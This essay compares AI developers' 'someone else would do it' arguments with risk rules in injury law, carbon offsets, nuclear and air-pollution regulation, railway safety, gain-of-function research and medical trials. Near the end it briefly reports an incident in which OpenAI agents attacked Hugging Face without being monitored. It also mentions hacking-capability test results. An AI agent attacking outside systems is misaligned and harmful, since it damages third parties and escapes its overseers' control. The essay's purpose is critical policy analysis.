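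An agency that claims other coal would replace the coal it leases may still have to give a rational basis for the claim. But if it can treat the power stations that burn the coal as separate projects, it may not need to discuss their emissions. How far the ruling extends to coal leases is debatable, because the agency authorises the mining itself. Anyone trying to find out how much harm a decision adds is worse off with no estimate of those emissions than with a bad one, which they could at least challenge.

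### Injury law and the "but-for" test

Someone who sues over an injury normally has to show that it wouldn't have happened without the defendant's carelessness. This is a test of marginal harm. It works well when one careless driver hits one pedestrian, but it gives strange results when a harm has more than one cause, each enough to produce it alone.

In their brief on competitor baselines, Williams and colleagues describe a worker who has jobs at five asbestos mines. None of the mines protects its workers, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at its mine, because exposure at the other four was more than enough. The worker would have stayed healthy only if at least four mines had taken precautions. If a court applied the but-for test to each company separately, none would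 have to pay.

Some courts would hold all five companies liable, according to Williams and colleagues, because those courts abandon the but-for test in cases with several contributors. If they kept the test, each company's carelessness would protect the others from having to pay, and an employer would be safer from lawsuits when the rest of its industry was careless too.

Courts face another difficulty when only one defendant caused the harm but nobody can tell which. Suppose two companies each carelessly spill the same chemical, and only one of the spills reaches a family's well. If the spills were equally likely to reach it, the family can't show that either company probably did the damage. A court can instead make each company prove that its own spill was harmless, or accept proof that each spill increased the risk. A company that did no damage may then have to pay, but that seems fairer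 than leaving the family with the whole loss, since the company was careless and the family wasn't.

Courts have also refused to let countries use each other's inaction as an excuse. The Dutch government argued that Dutch emissions were too small to matter and that it couldn't solve climate change alone. In a 2018 ruling that the NSW Land and Environment Court quotes, the Hague Court of Appeal replied that this reasoning would let every country avoid acting because others hadn't acted. Because the case sought an order for the government to do more, rather than compensation, the court required only a real risk of harm and gave causation a limited role.

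Williams and colleagues think that AI companies could face similar liability if several models contributed to one person's injury, for instance by generating sexual images of someone without their consent. A company that had introduced a safeguard and later weakened it to match a competitor might be in a particularly bad position, because its earlier precautions would make it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. They present this as a possibility rather than a full legal analysis.

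These exceptions, like Shapley values, help decide who should pay, but they don't show what a company's choice would change. If four asbestos mines were certain to go on exposing the worker, precautions at the fifth wouldn't prevent the cancer. But the rule gives all five a reason to take precautions, because a company that expects to pay anyway can't save money by waiting for the others to improve.

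### Paying for harm that didn't happen

Sellers of carbon offsets also make claims about what would have happened otherwise, but they are paid according to how much worse it would have been. A forest owner might forecast that people would cut down 1,000 hectares of trees over ten years if nobody paid to protect them. If people cut down only 200, the owner sells credits for the other 800, which buyers use to cancel out their own emissions.

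Suppose people would have cut down only 300 hectares without the payments. Then the project saved 100 hectares, and seven-eighths of the credits represent trees that were never in danger. If the buyers would otherwise have cut their own emissions by the full amount of the credits, total emissions are higher than without the scheme.

Sellers of carbon credits gain from an exaggerated forecast because it produces more credits, and buyers gain because plentiful credits are cheap. Nobody in the transaction has a reason to object, and the people harmed by the extra emissions don't take part. An exporter's claim about a foreign product, by contrast, goes to officials who may want to keep the export control.

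An honest forecast can still be badly wrong. If crop prices fall, farmers might lose interest in clearing the land, and the owner would earn credits for a change in the market. Owners also know more than buyers about how threatened their forests are. Those whose trees are safe can earn credits without giving anything up, so they may be especially keen to join.

A better method is to have someone independent choose similar forests that receive no payments, and then compare how many trees people cut down in the two groups. A fall in crop prices would affect both groups. The comparison forests still have to be similar in the ways that matter, such as distance from roads, and people driven out of a protected forest mustn't move to the comparison forests. Otherwise the project will look better than it is.

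The Rocky Hill company argued that other people might cut emissions or plant enough trees to offset the emissions from its mine. The court called this speculative because the company hadn't committed itself to any "specific and certain action". The court would have considered a definite plan, such as planting a forest, but it would then have needed to know whether the forest would have grown anyway.

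AI developers make this kind of claim when they say their work prevents more harm than it causes, as Amodei does about Anthropic. Evaluators can compare a forest with similar forests, but they can't compare the AI industry with one that lacks Anthropic. They can therefore check only parts of the claim, such as whether a competitor adopted a particular safeguard because of Anthropic.

### Evidence that someone else can check

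SEMI's claim succeeded because it was about a particular kind of machine that officials could go and see. BLM pointed to other coal without naming a price or an amount, and the Rocky Hill company pointed to countries where somebody might open a mine. "Attackers can already do this with other models" is about as vague as BLM's and Rocky Hill's claims. A developer can make the claim testable by naming the other model, showing that attackers can get it, and measuring how well people do the same task with it.

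The decision also needs to come from someone who doesn't gain from it. OpenAI's framework lets the company itself decide whether it has confirmed that a competitor's safeguards are weaker, which is like letting SEMI rule on its own claim. An outside assessor such as METR could do the job that BIS does, if OpenAI had to accept the answer.

Independence doesn't guarantee a sound judgment, however. BLM had no mine of its own and still accepted a convenient assumption without evidence, while the Defense Department in the 1980s objected only when exporters were winning. An outside assessor of AI models might also be biased in either direction. Publishing the evidence, with the most dangerous details removed, would let others check whether the assessor had good reasons for the decision.

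## How do regulators limit added risk and total risk at once?

After an independent assessor establishes how much risk something adds, somebody still has to decide whether that is too much. Regulators of older industries seldom base this decision on added risk alone or total risk alone. American nuclear regulators, for example, limit both.

### Changes to a nuclear plant

The owner of a nuclear plant may want to test a pump less often, which saves money but slightly raises the chance of an accident that damages the reactor's core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has guidelines for such requests, known as Regulatory Guide 1.174. In its current version, NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), they depend on how much a change adds to the yearly chance of core damage:

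- **Less than 1 in a million.** The increase is very small, and the NRC will consider the change even if nobody has calculated the plant's total risk.
- **Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.** The NRC will consider the change only if the owner can reasonably show that the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000.
- **More than 1 in 100,000.** The NRC won't normally consider the change.

Suppose testing a pump less often adds 0.4 in a million to a plant's risk, and longer repairs to a backup generator add 6 in a million. Whether regulators would accept the added risk depends on the plant.

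| Change | Plant with a total of 30 in a million | Plant with a total of 300 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Pump (adds 0.4 in a million) | The NRC considers it | The owner should look for ways to lower the risk instead |
| Generator (adds 6 in a million) | The NRC considers it, because the total stays below 100 in a million | The NRC doesn't consider it |

The owner can skip calculating the total risk for the pump, which saves a lot of work. But if there are signs that the total is considerably above 1 in 10,000, such as a history of safety problems at the plant, the guide says the focus should be on reducing it. Such signs therefore matter even without a precise estimate.

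A change that meets these limits must also leave the plant with enough independent layers of protection and enough safety margin, and the owner has to monitor the effects afterwards. The change also has to pass a similar test, with each limit ten times stricter, for accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can take shelter or leave.

Without further rules, the owner of the safer plant could make 70 changes that each added just under 1 in a million, and the total would rise from 30 to almost 100 in a million. To prevent this, the NRC expects the plant's risk model to include the effects of earlier changes. Owners have to list separately any changes they have submitted that aren't in the model yet. If the risk gets close to a limit, the NRC also wants to see how the total has changed over time, what benefit the new change brings, and whether the owner could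 get that benefit with less risk.

When plant owners combine several changes in one request, they shouldn't offset a higher risk from fairly likely events, such as a broken steam generator tube, with a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as an earthquake. Under a similar rule, an AI company couldn't excuse weaker protection against everyday misuse by pointing to research that might prevent a rare catastrophe.

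The guide limits the risk from each plant but not the combined risk from all plants. If 100 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 1% per year.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting plant owners approve some changes themselves. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), describes the limits. A change could add no more than 1 in 2 million to the yearly chance of core damage, and the plant's total would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. The limit on the total would apply even to very small changes, which it does not under the present guide.

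The committee supports the proposal but notes that owners would get little guidance on how to judge whether enough layers of protection and safety margin remain. NRC staff check those judgments now, and the committee wants them to focus on those judgments in their first audits of owners' decisions. The estimate of a plant's total risk would also matter more, because an owner starting from 30 in a million could approve about 140 such changes before reaching the limit. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a set of slides from August, listed the final rule as expected in December 2026.

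### An allowance that all polluters share

Air pollution has many sources, so a limit on each one wouldn't be enough. The US Clean Air Act sets a national ceiling for each of several common pollutants. Where the air is cleaner than the ceiling, the Act also limits how much worse it may get. All the polluters in an area share this allowance, called an increment.

For nitrogen dioxide, a gas from engines and power stations, the ceiling is a yearly average of 100 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The increment is 25 micrograms in most areas and 2.5 in large national parks and wilderness areas. Regulators measure the increment from the pollution level on a baseline date, roughly when the first company applied for a permit to build a large new source of pollution in the area.

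Suppose the level was 30 micrograms on that date. New sources can raise it to at most 55. If each new factory adds 3 micrograms, eight factories use 24 of the 25 allowed, and a ninth can't open unless it adds no more than 1 microgram or another source cuts back. Because the baseline stays at 30, pollution can't drift past 55, however many factories companies build there.

Each limit prevents pollution that the other would allow. With only the ceiling, the air in this area could deteriorate from 30 micrograms to 100. An area that started at 90 could reach 115 if the increment were the only limit. The law applies whichever limit is stricter, so the second area can add only 10 micrograms.

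A shared allowance tends to favour whoever applies first, but a large new source must also use the best pollution controls available, even if plenty of the allowance is left. This makes it harder for early applicants to waste the allowance.

A similar scheme for AI would address the problem of several developers each adding a little risk. But air regulators can measure nitrogen dioxide and usually estimate a planned factory's contribution with a computer model. An AI regulator couldn't measure the chance of a catastrophe this way, so it would struggle to divide the allowance.

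### Britain's limits and the duty to go below them

Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an annual risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers in all but exceptional cases. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who usually haven't chosen the risk and aren't paid to take it. For both groups, the regulator treats an annual risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

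Between those levels, an employer has to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose 100 workers each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in a given year, and a new guard on their machines would halve it. Over 20 years the guard would prevent half a death on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the guard is worth £1 million. A guard that cost £1.5 million would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, but the employer would probably have to buy it, because £1.5 million isn't grossly more than £1 million.

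The British system therefore uses total risk to decide whether an activity can go on at all, and differences in risk to decide which precautions it needs. An employer who has reduced a job's risk to 1 in 1,001 still has to consider further precautions. If the risk is 1 in 500, the employer can't keep the job going just because further precautions would be expensive.

American nuclear regulators may be moving away from a similar duty. In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", while keeping its dose limits. According to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), the agency thought the separate requirement could add cost and complexity without measurably improving safety. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said designers of new reactors were "trying to hit a moving target", because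 nobody could tell them how much shielding was reasonable.

The complaint about an open-ended duty is fair, but a company that only has to meet a limit has no legal reason to go below it, even when doing so would be cheap. If AI developers only had to meet a limit on total risk, they could offset any improvement in safety by releasing something more dangerous.

### At least as good as the old railway

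Some European railways have instead used the relative rule that a new system must be no more dangerous than existing ones. The French version applies the rule to overall safety, so a new train can, for example, have somewhat less safe doors if its brakes are safer.

Requiring a new railway line to be at least as safe as the old one saves regulators from deciding how many deaths are acceptable. The rule works reasonably well because railways are already fairly safe and keep good accident records. It would be a poor rule for an industry with a bad safety record. It also doesn't limit the total number of deaths, since a new line that is as safe per journey as the old one will have twice as many deaths if it carries twice as many people.

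The European Union's rules for assessing changes to railways deal with part of this problem. Engineers can justify a new system by comparing it with an old one, but the old one must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. The metal-on-metal hips at the end of DePuy's chain of 510(k) predicates would presumably have failed that test. Engineers can also follow established technical standards or estimate the risk directly. Direct estimates use an absolute standard, under which a technical failure that could cause a disaster with many deaths should happen no more than about once in a billion operating hours.

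### Proposed limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues think AI companies should start experimenting with limits of this kind, partly because a company that has to choose its limit in advance can't easily decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. A limit can also help a company spend its safety budget consistently. If it estimates different kinds of risk in the same units, it can see when it is spending heavily to remove a tiny risk while ignoring a much larger one.

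Koessler and colleagues also see a danger that companies will produce artificially low estimates to stay under the limit. Someone must also decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much a precaution may cost, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limits, because these are questions about what society will accept.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify risk. For cyberattacks, they divided crime into ten types, from phishing to attacks on national infrastructure. For each type, they multiplied the number of extra attacks AI would cause in a year by the share that would succeed and the damage each successful attack would do.

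Phishing is an example. They assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI, each costing the victim $10,000 if it succeeds. If AI adds 20% more attempts and 12% of those succeed, the added harm is

80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

They made this calculation for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and then adjusted the total for how widely the developer makes the model available. They compared the results with $1 billion a year, a figure taken from California's SB 53.

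| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | Below $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | $135.8 billion | No |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion | No |
| Anyone, with strong safety filters | $39.3 billion | No |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion | Yes, but only if the vetting works |
| The company's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion | Yes |

Anterola and colleagues concluded that only internal use was clearly acceptable for the most advanced models of June 2026. Access for vetted users might also be acceptable if independent auditors confirmed that the vetting kept out nearly all dangerous users. To stay under the $1 billion limit, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were open to everyone. Anterola and colleagues assumed about 0.5% in their estimate for vetted users,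 so vetting that let through just over three times as much access as they assumed would exceed the limit.

These figures are mostly guesses, as the researchers themselves say. They chose the figures for each type of crime so that the types would add up to $500 billion, a published estimate of the yearly cost of cybercrime that could be wrong by a factor of five in one direction or two in the other. They estimated how often an attack on a company's network would succeed in two ways, and got 60% and 8.4%. They also assumed that AI doesn't help defenders, which makes the added harm look larger. But they counted only extra attacks. If AI also raised the success rate of existing phishing attempts from 10% to 12%, that would add another $16 billion.

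Some of the conclusions hold despite these problems. Using 8.4% instead of 60% lowers the estimate for public access from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion. Even if better defences stopped all the extra phishing and other common crime, about $18 billion would remain. The conclusion about public access would change only if several of the guesses were badly wrong in the same direction, or if defenders gained about as much from AI as attackers did.

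The limit is more doubtful. SB 53 uses $1 billion for a single disaster, while most of the harm in this estimate comes from millions of small crimes. A limit of $1 billion a year is also strict, at only 0.2% of the estimated cost of cybercrime, but the NRC's safety goals for nuclear power are similar. They set the acceptable risk from nuclear power at 0.1% of the other risks the public faces.

The baseline is a world without AI, so competitors' releases don't change it, but the limit applies to each model separately. Ten models that each added $0.9 billion would all pass and could together add $9 billion. A shared allowance like the one for air pollution would limit the combined total.

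Anterola and colleagues based their minimum standard for cyberattacks on a capability test rather than on the dollar figures. They proposed that developers add safeguards once a model can complete a particular 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. No model had done this before 2026. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI had a threshold for hacking ability and responded with extra safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no such threshold, so it didn't require a response. A common standard would have covered both companies.

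They also proposed a standard for automated AI research, which a model meets if it makes progress at least five times as fast as the trend for three months. Anthropic's threshold is twice the trend for a year. Both amount to twelve months of extra progress, since (5 − 1) × 3 and (2 − 1) × 12 are both 12. But a company whose progress stayed at double the trend would never meet the proposed standard. A shared minimum can therefore be weaker than the rules some companies already have, so it should add to those rules instead of replacing them.

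### When nobody can estimate the risk

Anterola and colleagues couldn't set any numerical limit for biological weapons. Researchers can ask experts for probabilities, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check an estimate against what has happened, whereas this is possible to some extent for cybercrime. No existing test is at once hard enough for current models, independently validated and able to cover every step of an attack. Uplift trials usually cover only some steps.

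The uncertainty of risk estimates is the main objection to limits on total risk from AI, and a serious one. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, a developer can nearly always find reasonable assumptions that put the estimate under the limit.

Nuclear risk estimates have gaps too. The NRC admits its models can't directly account for how well a plant is managed, which can matter a great deal in an accident. It chose to allow only small increases in risk, although it could have let owners remove any protection that wasn't strictly necessary for adequate safety. It did so partly because of these uncertainties and partly because new safety problems kept appearing even in a mature industry. Owners also have to justify their estimates. In AI, by contrast, people often treat uncertainty as a reason to have no limit yet.

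Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued in 2025 that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones of their own. They said this holds AI to a lower standard than nuclear and other safety-critical systems have to meet. They also objected that the companies are deciding how much risk other people should bear, when that should be a democratic decision.

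If AI had to meet the NRC's goal, the yearly chance of AI killing everyone could be no higher than 0.1% of an American's yearly chance of dying in an accident. That chance is roughly 1 in 2,000, so the limit would be about 1 in 2 million. No developer could currently show that its models meet this standard.

Khlaaf and West seem right that the burden of proof is misplaced, but copying the nuclear numbers wouldn't fix that. AI developers lack the failure records that nuclear engineers use, so a regulator that imposed the 1 in 2 million limit now would probably either halt development completely or receive a lot of invented calculations.

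The NRC's treatment of very small increases in risk may be easier to copy. A plant's owner doesn't have to calculate the plant's total risk for these increases, but signs that the total is high are enough to shift attention to reducing it. An AI regulator could also act without a precise estimate, for instance by treating a break-in like the one at Hugging Face as a sign of high total risk. The developer would then have to show why it should be allowed to add more risk before reducing the existing risk.

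## How is research judged when it creates the danger it studies?

Some researchers create or tolerate a danger to learn how to protect people from it. AI developers do this when they test a model's hacking ability. Virologists have made germs more dangerous to prepare for natural outbreaks, and medical researchers have left some participants without a treatment to find out whether a cheaper one works. The risk from a nuclear plant, by contrast, is a by-product of making electricity.

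### The dispute over bird flu

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. The natural virus often killed the people it infected but didn't spread reliably between people. Another virologist, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, reached a similar result by a different method. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes how the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended against publication, and how flu researchers paused such work. The board later reversed its recommendation, and journals published both papers in 2012.

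All the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural strains, though no single strain had them all, so a similar virus might have evolved without the research. This is an unusual form of the argument that someone else would do it anyway, and it has the same weakness, because nobody knew whether natural evolution would take years or millennia.

### Estimating deaths or comparing strains

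In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby tried to estimate the absolute risk. Records from high-security American laboratories suggested about two accidental infections a year for every 1,000 laboratories. Models gave a 5% to 60% chance that such an infection would spread around the world. Multiplying these figures, each laboratory would have roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people.

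*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis by the philosopher Michael Selgelid, quotes a summary that gives a range of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The 2,000 figure multiplies the lower estimate of the death toll by the higher estimate of its probability. Using the lower estimate for both would give 200.

Lipsitch and Inglesby chose this method because they thought the record of past accidents was good enough to support a numerical estimate. Fouchier started from the same data, allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory, and concluded that the laboratory would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million, so a regulator with a limit on total risk could have approved or banned the same experiment depending on which estimate it believed.

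Fouchier's figure is hard to accept because it doesn't account for the chance that his calculation is wrong. If there is even a 1% chance that it is wrong and the true risk is 0.01% a year, the overall risk is at least 1 in a million a year, about 33,000 times his estimate.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for an independent assessment, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, explains that his team at Gryphon estimated how the risk changes when a laboratory works with a modified strain instead of an unmodified one, which mostly avoided the argument about absolute numbers. For example, the team set the chance of a laboratory infection from work with seasonal flu as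 the baseline of 1, and estimated the chance from work with past pandemic strains, under stricter containment, at 0.10.

Gryphon Scientific compared modified strains with unmodified ones partly because many safer ways of answering the same questions use unmodified strains. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) quotes another of Gryphon's reasons, that an absolute estimate would rest on weak data. If accidents are equally likely with both strains, dividing one risk by the other cancels out the unknown accident rate, but the resulting ratio doesn't show how many deaths the modified strain would add.

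Several of Gryphon's conclusions compare modified strains with a dangerous baseline, the 1918 flu, which killed tens of millions of people. Casagrande put the use of that comparison on the agenda of a meeting in February 2016. A new strain could be no worse than the 1918 flu and still be dangerous, much as an artificial hip could be no worse than three that have already failed and still be unsafe.

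Gryphon treated published information in the same way. If someone had already published a method for giving a virus a dangerous trait, Gryphon counted no remaining risk from that information. It did consider how simple the methods were, but a clearer or better-known account can still reach people who never found the original, as in the example of the two equally capable tools.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate covered accidents but not theft or sabotage, which Gryphon thought deserved as much consideration. The estimate also didn't show how much risk would remain if the same laboratories switched to unmodified strains.

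Gryphon's report did contain enough information for others to estimate the total risk. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses it to put the yearly chance that an accident in this kind of American research will cause a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. The paper then doubles that range to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Over 30 years, the chance is between 0.5% and 21%. Many people might accept a 0.5% chance for the sake of better vaccines, but surely very few would accept 21%.

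### From a funding pause to a funding ban

In October 2014, the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new or stronger abilities, while it worked out a policy. The pause covered research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, according to NSABB (2016). It ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. Applicants had to show, among other things, that no feasible and equally effective method would answer the same question with less risk.

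That is a strict requirement, but it applied only to proposals that reached the reviewers. The agencies that funded the research decided which experiments needed the extra review, and they had little reason to send many to the panel. Reason (2025) reports that the panel saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged.

In 2024 the government merged these rules with older ones on research that people could misuse. The new policy still left the funding agencies to decide which experiments qualified for tougher review. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH said in its *Implementation Update* that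 it would accept no new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and planned to suspend existing projects.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on July 20, 2026, bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions, neither of which includes a number. The research must be likely enough to change a germ or toxin in one of seven ways, most of which make it more dangerous than it was. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as so many hospital admissions that the health system can't function properly. The first condition is mostly relative, because it compares the changed germ or toxin with the original, while the second depends on the absolute severity of the harm.

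If a project might meet both conditions, the researchers and their institution must assess its risks and benefits and write a plan that keeps it out of the banned category. A new independent body then reviews the project and makes a recommendation to the funding agency. The policy no longer includes the 2017 test of whether a safer method would answer the question. Researchers have to modify an experiment that would otherwise fall under the ban, but they don't have to show that the modified version is the safest one available.

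The policy describes banned research as work that nobody should do "in any circumstance". But under a footnote, officials should weigh the benefits for new medicines and vaccines against the possible harm, so the ban is less absolute than it sounds. The ban also applies only to federal funding. Institutions that receive none are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and some of the banned work could presumably continue with private or foreign funding.

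Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Lipsitch, one of these scientists, thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A laboratory change that makes tuberculosis somewhat more dangerous might easily meet the relative condition without threatening society as a whole.

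The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, objects that stopping research is also risky, because it could leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that suspended projects would stay paused until it had issued its own requirements, which were due in mid-November. A week after that deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes, still described them as awaited.

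### What counts as minimal risk?

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, trace the test that the 2026 policy dropped to the Nuremberg Code, a set of rules for research on people that American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. Under the code, an experiment that endangers human life must offer humanitarian benefits that outweigh the risk and that nobody could get by safer means. Lipsitch and Galvani applied this to flu research and argued that safer methods would also do more for vaccines and surveillance. The case for strict rules is arguably stronger in flu research than in drug trials, because people endangered by a pandemic, unlike trial volunteers, cannot refuse to take part.

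American rules for research on people also use a standard called minimal risk. A study meets it if the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine medical and psychological examinations. Review boards can approve such studies more quickly. The standard matters most for children, who can't consent for themselves. If a study offers a child no direct benefit, the rules generally allow at most a minor increase over minimal risk.

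The rules don't specify whether "daily life" means the participant's own or that of an average healthy person in a safe environment.

Suppose children in one neighbourhood each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a serious injury at home, while the average healthy child has a 1 in 50,000 chance. A study would add a 1 in 2,000 chance. The study passes if the review board uses these children's existing risk as the baseline, because it adds only half of that, but it fails if the board uses the average healthy child's risk, because it adds 25 times as much. Using participants' own risk as the baseline therefore gives researchers a reason to recruit people who are already in danger. In 2004, an Institute of Medicine committee recommended using the healthy child's risk instead.

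### Lead paint in Baltimore

In the 1990s the Kennedy Krieger Institute, a children's research centre in Baltimore linked to Johns Hopkins University, studied cheaper ways to reduce the danger from lead paint in old houses. Lead paint can damage children's brains, and most of the cheap housing in the area had it. Removing it completely cost so much that some landlords might have abandoned their buildings instead. The researchers arranged for houses to get different levels of partial repair and measured the lead in the houses' dust and in the blood of the young children who lived there.

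The families of two children sued. According to Maryland's highest court in *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), researchers collected dust from Ericka Grimes's home in March 1993 and found areas with high lead levels, but didn't tell her mother until December. In the meantime, the lead in Ericka's blood rose from 9 to 32 micrograms per decilitre. The official level of concern was 10.

The institute had a serious argument based on marginal risk. Many of these children would have lived with lead paint anyway, often in unrepaired houses, so the study may have reduced the risk for a typical participant. A review board could have found that a partly repaired house posed no more than minimal risk if its baseline was the children's own lives, but not if its baseline was a healthy child in a lead-free home.

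The argument was weaker for any family that could have found a safer home but moved into one of the study's houses, and the study encouraged landlords to rent to families with young children. The argument also didn't excuse the delay in warning Ericka's mother. A prompt warning would have taken almost no effort, so the study should be compared with the same study run with prompt warnings.

The court ruled that researchers can owe participants a legal duty of care and sent the cases back for trial, without deciding whether the institute had been negligent. It also said that parents can't consent to research that offers their child no treatment and carries any risk to health. It later explained that it meant any risk beyond the minimal risk in every activity.

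### Placebos in the HIV trials

In 1994 an American and French trial showed that a long course of the drug AZT cut the rate at which mothers passed HIV to their babies from about 25% to 8%. Few poor countries could afford it. In Malawi the drugs for one woman and her baby cost more than 600 times the country's annual health spending per person. Researchers therefore began testing shorter, cheaper treatments in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, and in most of the trials some women received a placebo.

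Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, criticized these trials in 1997. They counted 16 in developing countries, 15 of which withheld HIV drugs from some or all of the women. Researchers couldn't have done this in the United States, where participants had access to AZT. Lurie and Wolfe argued that the women went without the drug because of its price, not because doctors doubted that it worked, and that researchers from rich countries could provide it. They wanted the trials to compare the short course with the long one. A Harvard team was already doing this in Thailand, so a safer design was evidently possible.

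Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, defended the use of placebos. They argued that the countries needed to know whether the short course was better than what women there already received, which was usually nothing. Comparing it with the long course might show only that it was somewhat worse. Without a placebo group, nobody could then be sure that it was better than no treatment, because transmission rates vary between populations. They added that local ethics committees had approved the trials and that women given a placebo were no worse off than if the trial had never taken place.

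The full report of a trial in Thailand, published in 1999, found that 18.9% of babies in the placebo group were infected, compared with 9.4% in the group whose mothers took the short course. Each group had about 200 women, so the effect of giving a placebo depends on the baseline:

| Baseline for the placebo group | Infections under the baseline | Infections added by using a placebo |
|---|---|---|
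| No trial | 38 | 0 |
| The short course | 19 | 19 |
| The long course, at the rate in the 1994 trial | 17 | 21 |

The researchers didn't know beforehand that the short course worked, so it would be unfair to blame them for the 19 infections. But they did know the long course worked, although they couldn't be sure it would work as well in Thailand.

The best argument for the placebo trials is that they could produce results sooner. If a country has 50,000 births a year to women with HIV and would give all these women the short course as soon as a trial succeeded, a year's delay would mean about 4,750 more infected babies. This argument holds only if the placebo design is faster and the country provides the drug afterwards, and Varmus and Satcher's critics could reasonably question both assumptions.

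The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, now generally requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one. They can use a placebo if there are compelling scientific reasons, but not if going without the best treatment would expose participants to "additional risks of serious or irreversible harm". HIV infection in a baby is a serious and irreversible harm, so it wouldn't be enough to justify a placebo by saying that the women would otherwise have received nothing.

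### Safeguards in both fields

Both kinds of research now usually need independent review before they start. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) names committees for biosafety, research on people, and research on animals as the three foundations of oversight at research institutions. Prior review matters because nobody can undo an infection or brain damage from lead.

The reviewers aren't always very independent. Johns Hopkins's own board approved the Baltimore study, and the Maryland court criticised the board for suggesting how the researchers could describe the study to fit the federal rules. The new body for pathogen research is separate from the scientists' institutions, but the funding agencies are setting it up. It relies on scientists to identify their own dangerous projects, though it may audit up to 25% of declarations that a project isn't dangerous. If each declaration has a 25%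 chance of being audited, a scientist who makes one false declaration a year has about a 32% chance of avoiding an audit for four years.

Looking for a safer method is often easier than estimating the total risk. Lipsitch and Fouchier could disagree by a factor of millions about a laboratory's chance of causing a pandemic and still agree that a computer model can't infect anyone. Similarly, it was clear without knowing the total risk from AI that OpenAI should have monitored the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The hard part is deciding whether the safer method answers the same question, which was the main disagreement over the HIV trials.

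Looking for safer methods doesn't help if even the safest one is too dangerous, so both fields also set limits that don't depend on what would have happened otherwise. The Nuremberg Code rules out almost any experiment that researchers have reason to expect will kill or disable someone, even if the participant was likely to die anyway. Such limits can block a study that would have left everyone better off, including the participants. But without these limits, researchers could do the most dangerous studies on whoever had the worst alternatives, and would have less reason to look for safer methods.
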